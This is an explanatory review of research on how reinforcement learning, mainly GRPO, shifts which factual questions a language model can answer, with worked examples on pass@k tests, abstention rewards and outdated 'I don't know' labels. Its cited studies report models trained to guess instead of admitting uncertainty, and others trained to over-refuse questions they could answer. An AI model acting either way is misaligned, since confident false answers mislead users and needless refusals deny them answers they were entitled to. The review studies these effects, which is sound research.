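# Tracking What a Language Model Knows While Reinforcement Learning Changes It

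## What is a model's knowledge boundary, and why does training need one?

A large language model stores many facts in its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, but it also produces fluent false answers, called hallucinations. A model's knowledge boundary is the division between questions it can answer using only its parameters and questions it cannot, according to a stated test. Developers want a model to answer the first kind of question and, for the second, to say "I don't know" (an abstention) or call a tool such as a search engine. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the scores its outputs earn, is now a common way to teach this behaviour. This training also changes the model, so a list of answerable questions made beforehand may not be accurate for the trained model.

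Suppose a model is asked ten times, in separate conversations, which treaty ended the Russo-Persian War of 1804 to 1813. It gives the correct answer, the Treaty of Gulistan, three times and names some other treaty seven times. The weights must hold something relevant, because a random pick from all the treaties in history would almost never produce Gulistan. Yet a person who relied on a single reply would get a false answer seven times in ten. Whether the model "knows" the answer therefore depends on the test, and researchers have used several.

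### Policies, rollouts and the GRPO update

The replies differ because a language model generates text by drawing each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution. At any given step of training, the model therefore defines a distribution over whole responses to a prompt, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy, including the whole sequence of actions if the model can use tools. The success probability, p, is the chance that one rollout answers a given prompt correctly. Three successes in ten tries give an estimate of about 0.3 for p, with a wide margin of error.

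Training also needs a score for each rollout. For a factual question, a program can compare the response with an answer key and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Researchers call this a verifiable reward. Papers differ in how they check for a match. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses exact match with the key as its main measure of accuracy, while *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger language model to judge whether the response and key agree. The judge could accept a reply such as "the peace signed at Gulistan" even if it doesn't exactly match the key.

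The usual training algorithm in this work is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for a mathematics model. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect and measures each rollout against that prediction. GRPO does without the second network. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and measures each one against the group. If the rewards are r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

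A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. A positive advantage leads the update to make that rollout more probable, and a negative one to make it less probable.

Suppose the treaty question comes up in training and two of eight rollouts name Gulistan. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so their mean is 0.25. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 1.5, which gives a standard deviation of √(1.5 / 8) = 0.433. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Dividing by eight follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Some software divides by seven instead, which gives +1.62 and −0.54, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.

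With rewards of 0 and 1, as in *Token Hidden Reward* (2025), a correct rollout has an advantage of √((1−q)/q) and a wrong one has −√(q/(1−q)), where q is the fraction of the group that is correct. Correct answers are therefore reinforced more strongly when they are rare. In a group of eight, a single correct answer has an advantage of +2.65, while each of seven correct answers has +0.38. When all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt on that step. The standard deviation is then zero too, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. If the probability of a correct answer is p = 0.3, a group of eight contains no correct answer about 6 per cent of the time.

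Training data is on-policy if it is sampled from the current policy, and off-policy if it comes from an earlier or different model. GRPO is close to on-policy because its rollouts come from the policy as it stood just before the update. When the trainer makes several updates from one batch, the current policy moves slightly away from the one that produced the rollouts. GRPO compensates by weighting each advantage with an importance ratio, as *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains. The ratio is the probability of the sampled tokens under the current policy, divided by their probability under the policy that produced them. A clipping rule limits how much a ratio away from 1 can affect the update, and a penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model. None of these steps corrects an outdated label, such as an "unanswerable" label that someone gave the treaty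 question based on an earlier model.

### Why a reward for correct answers alone favours guessing

If the model can also reply "I don't know" and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining earns 0, while an attempt with probability p of being correct earns p on average. Attempting an answer is therefore never worse than abstaining, however small p is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about benchmarks, where a model that guesses when unsure outscores a similar model that admits uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives never abstaining as the optimal strategy under such grading, and lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench among the widely cited tests that use it.

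The incentive reaches the weights through the advantage. If one of the six wrong treaties in the worked group were an "I don't know" instead, its reward would still be 0 and its advantage still −0.58, the same as for an invented treaty. In a group with no correct answer, every response has an advantage of zero. So this reward never favours abstention, and a single lucky guess in the group gives abstention a negative advantage.

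Gao and colleagues observed the effect on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on 6.0 per cent of the questions when the prompt invited it to, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 32.5 per cent. After GRPO with the 0-or-1 reward, both figures were zero. Llama's share of correct answers rose from 38.7 to 56.3 per cent, and its share of false answers fell from 55.3 to 43.7 per cent. Qwen's share of correct answers also rose, from 23.0 to 37.0 per cent, but its share of false answers rose from 44.5 to 63.0 per cent. Correctness-only training can therefore reduce hallucination in a model that rarely abstained before training and increase it in one that abstained often. *BAPO* (2026) reports a similar collapse in models that search. After GRPO that rewarded only correctness, on 5,000 questions that each require several facts, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct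 said "I don't know" much less often.

A trainer can try to remedy this by rewarding abstention, but a reward that ignores the question also encourages the model to decline questions it could have answered. In one of Gao and colleagues' runs, a fixed scale of rewards led the policy to abstain on everything. A trainer would rather reward "I don't know" only when the model can't answer, which requires judging whether each training question is within the model's reach. If the treaty question is judged beyond reach, training pushes the model to withhold "Gulistan". If it is judged within reach, training pushes the model to keep trying, even though it will name some wrong treaties along the way.

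### Four tests of the boundary

The most common test is also the most generous, because one correct response is enough to put a question within the boundary. *TIAR* (2026) describes the standard recipe, which is to sample several responses to each question and, if none is correct, mark the question as outside the model's knowledge and make "I don't know" the target answer. Gao and colleagues apply the same rule to the group of rollouts that GRPO already generates, as do Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *REIN*, with groups of 16.

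The chance that a question passes is known as pass@k, where k is the number of rollouts. One rollout fails with probability 1 − p. If the rollouts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the treaty question, with p = 0.3, the chance of at least one correct answer is 30 per cent with one rollout, 94 per cent with eight and 99.7 per cent with sixteen. A question with p = 0.02 passes 15 per cent of the time with eight rollouts, 28 per cent with sixteen and 92 per cent with 128. As the number of rollouts k grows, any question with p above zero ends up inside the boundary. The test also fails to separate knowledge from luck when there are few possible answers. With eight rollouts, random guessing passes a yes-or-no question 99.6 per cent of the time and a four-option question 90 per cent of the time. The risk is small for birthdays, where guessing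 random dates passes about one question in 23 with sixteen rollouts.

A stricter test puts a threshold on p itself. *Trust Within?* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents KbPO, a method for training models that decide when to search. KbPO samples several responses from the model with its weights frozen and without retrieval, and treats a question as known if the fraction matching the answer key is at least 0.6. The treaty question, at 0.3, falls well short. Under the at-least-one rule with sixteen rollouts, a question has an even chance of passing at a p of about 0.04, so that rule has a gradual cutoff around 0.04. Many questions lie between 0.04 and 0.6, and what the model learns from them depends on the choice of test.

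Both tests need an answer key. Other researchers check whether a model's responses agree with each other, assuming that a model repeats what it has learned and varies what it makes up. This held in one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, where a model asked three times for the first author's birthday gave three different wrong dates. Feng and colleagues measure this agreement with what they call semantic stability. An encoder converts each response into a vector, and responses with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A question's semantic stability is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses. It is 1 when all the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they spread out.

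For the treaty question, we can count two replies as similar only if they name the same treaty. (A real encoder would rate any two treaties as fairly similar, so the differences below would be smaller.) Ten replies make 45 pairs. If the seven wrong replies name seven different treaties, the only matching pairs are the three among the correct replies, or 7 per cent. If all seven instead name the Treaty of Turkmenchay, which ended the next war between the same two empires in 1828, 24 pairs match, or 53 per cent, and 21 of them are pairs of wrong replies. Kalai and colleagues report a real case. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", a model replied "2" or "3" in all ten trials. Every reply was wrong, but because there were only two different answers, at least 20 of the 45 pairs must match.

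KbPO first divides the questions by match rate. It then uses stability only to choose the clearest training examples, which are known questions with stable responses and unknown questions with unstable ones. The treaty question counts as unknown whether the model's wrong answers are scattered or repeated. It would be a good example of a knowledge gap if they were scattered, but if the model answered Turkmenchay seven times, the question would rank low and might be dropped from the training set. The method still needs an answer key to calculate match rates, a requirement Feng and colleagues list as a limitation.

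*Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) draws the boundary without an answer key. It applies reinforcement learning to the questioner. A stronger model composes questions for a smaller target model, and an agent earns a reward equal to the change in the entropy of the target's response from one question to the next. Entropy, −Σ P(w) log P(w) over the vocabulary, is low when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens and high when it is spread over many. Like agreement among several samples, it measures how concentrated the policy is, but it is calculated from the token probabilities of a response. Wang and Lu found two peaks in entropy across more than 2,000 responses. They class a question as within the boundary if the entropy is 40 or less and beyond it if the entropy is 170 or more. About a fifth of the questions fall in between.

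Those values call for some caution. A single distribution over 32,000 tokens, the size of LLaMA's vocabulary, has an entropy of at most 10.4 in natural logarithms or 15 in bits, so a score of 170 is presumably a sum over the tokens of a response. Long responses would then score high regardless of what the model knows. The examples that Wang and Lu print fit this reading. The low-scoring questions call for a name, while the high-scoring ones, such as "Are there limits to human creativity?", invite a paragraph. One low-scoring question, at 26.63, is "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" Russia and Persia fought more than one war, so Gulistan and Turkmenchay are both defensible answers, and a model could score equally low while naming a treaty that ended neither war.

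Wang and Lu also compared entropy with seven other confidence measures on three human-written sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Entropy had the highest average accuracy over the two kinds of question on all three sets, at 66.6 to 70.2 per cent, compared with 61.5 to 63.1 per cent for the best alternative on each. A measure that classified every question the same way would score 50 per cent. Entropy therefore helps distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, but not accurately enough to replace an answer key where one exists.

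For a model with tools, a more practical test is whether a question requires one. Chen and colleagues sample rollouts with and without access to a search engine. If any rollout without the tool is correct, they place the question within the model's own knowledge and treat the search as redundant. This applies the at-least-one rule to the decision of whether to search. With eight rollouts without the tool, the treaty question would count as needing no search 94 per cent of the time, even if searching would raise the model's success rate on it from 0.3 to nearly 1.

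The table shows each test applied to the ten replies from the start of the section. The agreement cut-off of one half is only for illustration.

| Test | All seven wrong replies name Turkmenchay | The seven wrong replies name seven treaties |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct reply in ten | Within | Within |
| Success rate of 0.6 or more | Beyond | Beyond |
| At least half of all pairs of replies agree | Within (24 of 45) | Beyond (3 of 45) |
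| At least one correct reply without a tool | No tool needed | No tool needed |

Each of these tests is worth keeping despite the disagreements, because they serve different purposes. GRPO can reinforce a correct answer only if one appears in the group, so the at-least-one rule is a sensible guide to where more training might help. For someone who will read a single reply, the relevant measure is p, and 0.3 is poor. Of these measures, only agreement and entropy still work after deployment, when nobody has the answer key, but they measure confidence, and the model may be confident in the wrong treaty. Confusion arises when a method uses one test to decide what the model should learn and a reader interprets the result as if it came from another.

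### A boundary belongs to a policy

All four tests measure how a policy behaves under particular sampling conditions, not whether its weights store a fact. Huang and colleagues state that the boundary they estimate depends on the current policy, the group size and the decoding settings, and that a question beyond it may still concern something the parameters contain. They distinguish between a model that lacks the knowledge and one that has it but reaches the wrong conclusion through a faulty reasoning step. Sixteen failures in a row make the first explanation more likely but don't rule out the second. Wang and Lu treat the target model's knowledge state as hidden and keep only a probability for it, which they revise after every response.

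The treaty question shows how much p can change with the sampling settings, even when the weights stay the same. Temperature controls how random the draws are, and at temperature zero the model always takes the most probable next token. If the model's seven wrong replies all named Turkmenchay, it will most likely name Turkmenchay every time at temperature zero. Its p then drops from 0.3 to 0, and no number of rollouts will bring the question inside the boundary. If the seven wrong replies were all different, Gulistan was the most frequent answer, and setting the temperature to zero probably raises p from 0.3 to 1.

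## Does reinforcement learning change what a model can answer?

Changing the temperature changes p but leaves the weights the same. Reinforcement learning changes the weights and usually raises the model's share of correct answers, which can happen for several reasons. On the treaty question, the model might recall a stored fact more reliably and name Gulistan eight times in ten instead of three. It might have memorised a new fact, if it once named Gulistan by luck during training and the reward made that answer more probable. Or it might have stopped saying "I don't know" and started giving guesses it used to withhold, some of which are right. Training can also make a model lose answers it used to give, which researchers call forgetting. Each of these changes moves questions across a measured boundary, but an accuracy figure gives only their combined effect, so it can rise even when the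 model has forgotten some answers.

### More attempts or better answers

The accuracy-only runs by Gao and colleagues, on 19,200 training questions from Natural Questions, mix at least two of these changes, because both models stopped abstaining while they became more accurate. A simple first correction is to divide the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. Before training, this gives 41.2 per cent for Llama (38.7 / 94.0) and 34.1 per cent for Qwen (23.0 / 67.5).

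| Share of questions (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before training | 38.7 | 23.0 |
| Abstained before training | 6.0 | 32.5 |
| Correct among attempts before training | 41.2 | 34.1 |
| Correct after supervised fine-tuning (no abstentions) | 40.0 | 30.1 |
| Correct after accuracy-only GRPO (no abstentions) | 56.3 | 37.0 |

On this measure Llama's gain shrinks only from 17.6 points to 15.1, but Qwen's shrinks from 14.0 to 2.9. The smaller figure probably understates how much Qwen's recall improved. Qwen's earlier score of 34.1 per cent covers only the two thirds of questions it attempted, while its later score of 37.0 per cent covers all of them. Models tend to abstain when they are unsure, so the questions Qwen first declined were probably harder, and including them lowers the later average.

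If the trained Qwen answers 20 per cent of the formerly declined questions correctly, those questions supply 6.5 of its 37.0 points. The other 30.5 points would then come from questions it already attempted before training, on which its accuracy would have risen from 34.1 to 45.2 per cent. If it instead answers 43 per cent of the declined questions correctly, its greater willingness to answer explains the whole gain, and its accuracy on the other questions hasn't changed. The totals are consistent with both possibilities, and only a question-by-question comparison could decide between them. Llama's result is much less ambiguous. Even if it answered every formerly declined question correctly, that would account for only 6.0 points of its gain, and the other 11.6 would need a different explanation.

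The supervised fine-tuning runs, in which the model learns to reproduce the text of the answer key, are a rough control for the effect of greater willingness to answer. They also ended abstention, but they raised the share of correct answers by only 1.3 points for Llama and 7.1 for Qwen. If those gains reflect willingness alone, willingness explains about half of Qwen's improvement under GRPO and little of Llama's. The control is imperfect because supervised fine-tuning can also damage recall. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it lowered Llama's share of correct answers from 55.8 to 53.4 per cent, although Llama had almost never abstained there. The timing in Llama's GRPO run supports the control's result. Abstention fell to zero early and accuracy kept rising, so the later gains can't come from extra attempts.

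### Refusals on questions with no answer

A model's willingness to answer is easiest to isolate on questions that nobody could answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using PPO and a reward for correct answers. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions, for which the correct response was "I don't know". These included word problems with a missing condition and factual questions such as where all aliens are located.

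Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30 per cent of the unanswerable word problems in one set before training and 8 per cent afterwards. After training, the refusal rate was below 10 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations of four models and three problem sets. New knowledge could not have made these problems answerable, so the fall reflects only a change in willingness to answer.

Shi and colleagues largely reversed it by replacing 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable versions and giving a reward of 1 for declining those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85 per cent of the same word problems and 99 per cent of the unanswerable factual questions. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell modestly, from 90 to 85 per cent. With the same mix, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model still declined only 4 per cent of the word problems. It learned to refuse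 only when the share of unanswerable training problems was raised to 30 per cent.

All five of their answerable test sets were mathematical, so the 99 per cent refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions does not show whether the model also began to decline factual questions it could have answered. Their training labels also stay correct whatever the model learns, because a problem with a missing condition is always unanswerable. Labels for ordinary facts lack this advantage, since whether "unanswerable" is the right label for the treaty question depends on p.

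### Recall or new facts?

GRPO can teach a model facts, but slowly, because it can reinforce only answers the model has already produced. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a real recollection, and a guess repeated often enough becomes knowledge. On the training questions, we can't tell from the outcome alone whether the model recalled a fact or learned it from lucky guesses, so researchers look at facts that were absent from training.

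Gao and colleagues trained Llama only on general search queries, yet its share of correct answers to BioASQ's biomedical questions rose from 55.8 to 66.0 per cent. Llama had abstained on only 0.3 per cent of those questions before training, so a greater willingness to answer can't explain the ten-point gain. The training questions probably didn't contain many of the biomedical facts either.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, designed a study around this distinction. They asked models for a short answer with no reasoning beforehand, so that better reasoning would not be mistaken for better recall. They also searched for and removed test questions that asked about the same fact as a training question, even in different words. After GRPO on 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent correct, OLMo-2-7B from 22.8 to 36.9 and Qwen2.5-7B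 from 21.4 to 34.1. Supervised fine-tuning gained at most 2.6 points on the same test, so seeing the answers to other questions helped little. A model with 72 billion parameters also improved, from 34.6 to 49.6 per cent.

To find out where the gains came from, Yang, Zang and colleagues drew 128 answers to each test question from the untrained model and examined the questions it had got wrong at temperature zero. Training corrected about 52 per cent of those for which 9 to 16 of the 128 samples had been right, and 6 to 13 per cent of those for which none had. Even the latter corrections need not mean that the model learned a new fact, because a model with a 1 per cent chance of answering a question correctly will fail in all 128 tries about 28 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that training mostly makes unlikely stored answers more likely. Their pass@k curves support this. The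 trained models did as well with one or two samples as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32, and the gap had narrowed considerably by 256 samples.

Some of the rise could still come from the model being more willing to answer, since the score counts an abstention as a wrong answer. A few repairs may also be better guesses about the kind of answer a question expects. But neither possibility explains why repair rates follow the earlier sampling frequency so closely.

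Surprisingly, training only on questions the model had failed 128 times out of 128 recovered 83 per cent of the gain from the full training set. In a separate run, training on an equally large set of questions it had usually answered correctly recovered 31 per cent. The average reward on the hard questions began near zero and rose steadily, which suggests that rare correct rollouts appeared and GRPO reinforced them. Marking all of these questions "unknown" in advance and rewarding abstention on them would have discarded the most useful part of the data.

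However, none of the three models improved by even one point on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. They started between 3.6 and 5.4 per cent correct, so correct rollouts were presumably too rare to reinforce. Correct rollouts also have to be graded as correct. Replacing the language-model judge with exact matching cut Llama's gain on Natural Questions from 16.2 points to 2.0.

Two other works reach similar conclusions for models that reason before they answer. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) apply reinforcement learning to the reasoning that precedes a factual answer and report better recall on question sets outside the training data. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) objects that their design doesn't separate better access from exposure to new data. It instead trains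 a model on rare facts and tests it on common ones that involve different relations. After training, the model produced common facts that it had previously failed to give, which is hard to attribute to memorisation.

### The pass@k dispute

Researchers have argued about a broader version of this question since 2025, mostly using mathematics and code. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models, using up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 samples. In a separate run, accuracy on the training set rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256, the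 share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples, fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, but reduces the number of problems it can solve.

A base model with hundreds of tries may get the right number by accident, so they read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. Their evidence that the base model could have written the trained model's solutions is weaker. Those solutions had low perplexity under the base model, meaning it assigned them high probability, but the comparison used only two problems.

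Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, argue that the result depends on the choice of problems. Nobody knows exactly what a commercial base model has seen, so they trained small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. They applied GRPO to problems of various lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On problems of the original length, pass@1 rose but pass@128 didn't, as Yue and colleagues would predict. When they applied GRPO to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on longer ones, by up to 42 per cent.

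This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a skill by combining steps the model already knows. The finding applies less easily to isolated facts, because a model can't work out the name of a treaty by combining arithmetic steps. Another experiment in the paper, closer to the factual case, gave some problems a new setting, with different objects and wording, and varied how often the model had met that setting in pre-training. GRPO failed to carry the skill over when the setting made up 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data or less, and succeeded at 1 per cent, so the model needed some prior exposure for the reward to build on.

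In a later reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what the fall means. They followed individual problems through 20 passes over a training set. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early on, but the model later stopped solving a larger number of others. The fall in the total therefore hid real gains, though some of the apparent gains will be chance. A problem with a 0.002 chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row 60 per cent of the time, and would often be solved on a second run with no training at all. Their intervention is more convincing. Updating the model only on problems with no success in eight rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. Pass@256 could fall when they updated the model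 only on problems it already solved more often, and it fell further the higher the success rate on those problems.

They reason that a problem the model solves even once in eight attempts is already nearly certain to be solved at least once in 256, so more training on it can't help pass@256. Such training still concentrates probability on a few solutions. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6.

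Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, asked whether the crossing curves were statistically sound. Of nine public trained models, only one showed a crossing that narrowly passed a proper statistical test, and none did after a correction for testing several models. The limit on response length also distorted the comparison, because unfinished attempts count as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space on 30.6 per cent of its attempts, and its trained version on 12.2 per cent. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base at between about 10 and 60 samples, while two with 7 billion showed no reliable loss. In Yang's own GRPO runs, all four trained versions fell behind at about 200 samples and stayed behind up to 4,096. The effect Yue and colleagues described is therefore real, but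 less general than it appeared from their curves.

Studies of the models' internals don't settle the question either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were statistically indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly present at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the final output distribution but leaves the internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. The two papers cover different features, so both could be right.

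### How the definition decides the verdict

Much of the disagreement depends on how many attempts a model gets before we say it can't answer. Suppose training raises p, the probability that a single attempt is correct, from 0.05 to 0.30 on one question.

| Test | Before, p = 0.05 | After, p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a single reply is correct | 5% | 30% |
| Chance of at least one correct reply in 8 | 34% | 94% |
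| Chance of at least one correct reply in 16 | 56% | 99.7% |
| Chance of at least one correct reply in 256 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| Success rate of 0.6 or more | Beyond | Beyond |

The same change in the policy leads to three different conclusions, depending on how the boundary is defined. With eight samples, the question was probably beyond the boundary before training and is now almost certainly within it. With 256 samples, it was within the boundary all along, and training taught the model nothing new. Under the 0.6 threshold, it was beyond the boundary before training and still is.

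The table also helps in assessing a claim about search agents. *Knowledge Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a separate project from Gao and colleagues' KARL despite the shared acronym, reports that a trained agent scored as well with one attempt as its base model did with eight, and better with two than the base did with sixteen. The paper takes this as evidence that the agent gained abilities the base model lacked. But a rise in p from 0.05 to 0.35 would produce the same pattern, with pass@2 at 58 per cent after training and pass@16 at 56 per cent before. By the paper's own criterion, new ability should raise pass@k at every k, and sixteen attempts are too few to check that. The agent also solved some previously unsolved prompts, which is stronger evidence, although a few earlier failures can't show that p was zero.

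A trainer who labels each question from a group of eight or sixteen sampled answers doesn't need to wait for the dispute to end. Even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right, training moves the model's success rate on many questions through the range where those labels change.

### Answers that disappear

Labels can also change in the other direction. Yang describes two competition problems that a base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. Splitting each set of attempts in half gave the same result in both halves, so sampling noise can't explain the difference. The starting value of p for a question therefore doesn't determine its value after training.

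On average, hard problems became easier. The losses at large k came from the 2 to 3 per cent of problems that the base model had sometimes solved and the trained model no longer did. Over 99 per cent of the attempts on these problems ended normally with a final answer, but the model kept giving the same wrong one, often the base model's most common error. When Yang gave the trained model up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution from the base model and let it continue, it still failed to solve most of the problems. The same would happen with the treaty question if the model answered Gulistan three times in ten before training and Turkmenchay every time afterwards. Sixteen rollouts would then never produce Gulistan, and giving the model the start of a correct solution probably wouldn't either.

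GRPO seems to encourage such extremes. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks a small model's success rate on each GSM8K training problem over 50 passes, and finds that GRPO pushes the rates towards either 0 or 1. A question with an intermediate success rate is therefore likely to move towards one of the two, but its first label doesn't show which. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends counting the problems that the base model solved but the trained model doesn't, alongside the final score. If the score rises by ten questions in a hundred, the model could have gained ten and lost none, or gained fifteen and lost five. In the second case, twice as many of the original labels are wrong.

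## How do labels taken from an earlier model go wrong?

Early methods for teaching abstention tested the starting model once, labelled each question as answerable or not, and kept those labels as a fixed reference until training ended. Training changes which questions the model can answer, and the growing disagreement between the labels and the current policy is called drift. Drift can lead a trainer to reward the wrong response or to use data from which the model no longer learns anything.

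### Testing once, then training

Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used supervised fine-tuning to train models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. The method first finds the questions that the model can't answer correctly. It then fine-tunes the model with "I don't know" as the target response for those questions and the correct answer as the target for the others. The trained models also declined unknown questions in tasks outside the training data. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) used the method to train models that read retrieved documents because it had become widely used.

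Later accounts of the first step differ. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe checking one answer to each question against the key, while Gao and colleagues describe a test of consistency. If the model answers only once, the treaty question from the first section (p = 0.3) would be labelled "I don't know" 70 per cent of the time.

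Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning in a method called RLKF (reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback). They sampled several responses to each question from Llama 2-Chat 7B and built a preference pair, with a better response and a worse one. They ranked a correct answer above a refusal if every sample was correct, a correct answer above a wrong one if only some were, and a refusal above a wrong answer if none were. The treaty question would therefore produce a pair that ranks Gulistan above some other treaty, with no refusal. For questions without an answer key, they preferred an answer when more than half of the samples agreed and a refusal when fewer did.

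Xu and colleagues trained a reward model, a network that scores responses, on these pairs, then used PPO to train the language model to earn high scores. All the samples came from the starting model, and they finished training the reward model before PPO began, although they describe the boundary as determined dynamically. If the language model later learns to answer a question, the reward model may still score a refusal above the correct answer.

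On the trivia set TriviaQA, the untrained model without a system prompt gave 38.8 per cent wrong answers and 58.9 per cent correct ones. RLKF reduced these to 18.1 and 50.1 per cent. Drift may have caused some of the loss of correct answers, but the reward model also made mistakes from the start. On test pairs built in the same way, it picked the better response 84 per cent of the time for arithmetic and 67 per cent for GSM8K.

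Gao and colleagues argue that offline testing misses changes in the model's ability during training. They ran R-Tuning and a version of RLKF as baselines, and after training with either one, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer questions correctly on Natural Questions than it had before.

### Counting the wrong labels

Drift can reduce correct answers even when the model is learning. Suppose a trainer tests a model on 1,000 questions, finds that it can answer 400, and labels the other 600 "I don't know". The model then learns to answer 150 of those 600 during training and loses the ability to answer 30 of the original 400.

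| Label from the starting model | Answerable after training | Not answerable after training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 370 | 30 | 400 |
| "I don't know" | 150 | 450 | 600 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

The model can now answer 520 questions, 120 more than before, but 180 of the 1,000 labels (18 per cent) are wrong. A model that followed every label would attempt 400 questions, get 370 right and decline the other 600. It would give fewer correct answers than the starting model could, because it would fail on the 30 questions it can no longer answer and decline all 150 it has learned to answer.

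The 150 outdated "I don't know" labels teach the model to suppress correct answers. Suppose GRPO gives a reward of 1 for abstaining on these questions and 0 for anything else, and a group of eight rollouts contains five correct answers, two wrong ones and one abstention. The abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven responses get −0.38 each, so the update discourages the five correct answers as much as the two wrong ones. After enough updates, the model will rarely give the correct answer. It may then fail a new test on the question, and the outdated label would appear to have been right all along.

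The 30 outdated "answerable" labels encourage guessing. When only correct answers are rewarded, a single lucky guess in a group counts against abstention. If each response has a 0.02 probability of being correct, about 15 per cent of groups of eight contain a correct answer. The pressure to guess is weaker than the pressure to abstain in the previous case, and it may even restore the lost answer. Supervised fine-tuning encourages guessing more strongly, because it trains the model to reproduce the answer on every pass whether or not the model remembers the fact.

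The drift in the invented example, where 25 per cent of the "I don't know" labels became wrong, is not unusually large. In the experiments by Yang, Zang and colleagues described earlier, GRPO raised Llama-3.1-8B from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent correct on factual questions. Labelling each question from one answer before training would have marked 69.8 per cent of them "I don't know". By the end of training, at least 16.2 points of that 69.8, or 23 per cent of those labels, would have been wrong. However, those runs rewarded only correct answers. A model rewarded for abstaining on the same questions would probably learn fewer of the answers, so fewer of the labels would become outdated.

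### Dynamic conflict in supervised training

Zhu and colleagues described this problem in 2024 for supervised fine-tuning and named it dynamic conflict. They wanted to explain over-abstention, which they call over-refusal. In an earlier experiment they cite, training on "I don't know" labels reduced accuracy from 45.05 to 28.57 per cent on TriviaQA and from 24.65 to 15.93 per cent on Natural Questions.

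A second proposed cause, static conflict, would arise even if the model's knowledge never changed. Two questions can have very similar internal representations but different labels, because the model happened to answer one correctly and not the other. Training the model to decline one then tends to make it decline the other. So an accuracy loss after this kind of training isn't proof that the labels have become outdated.

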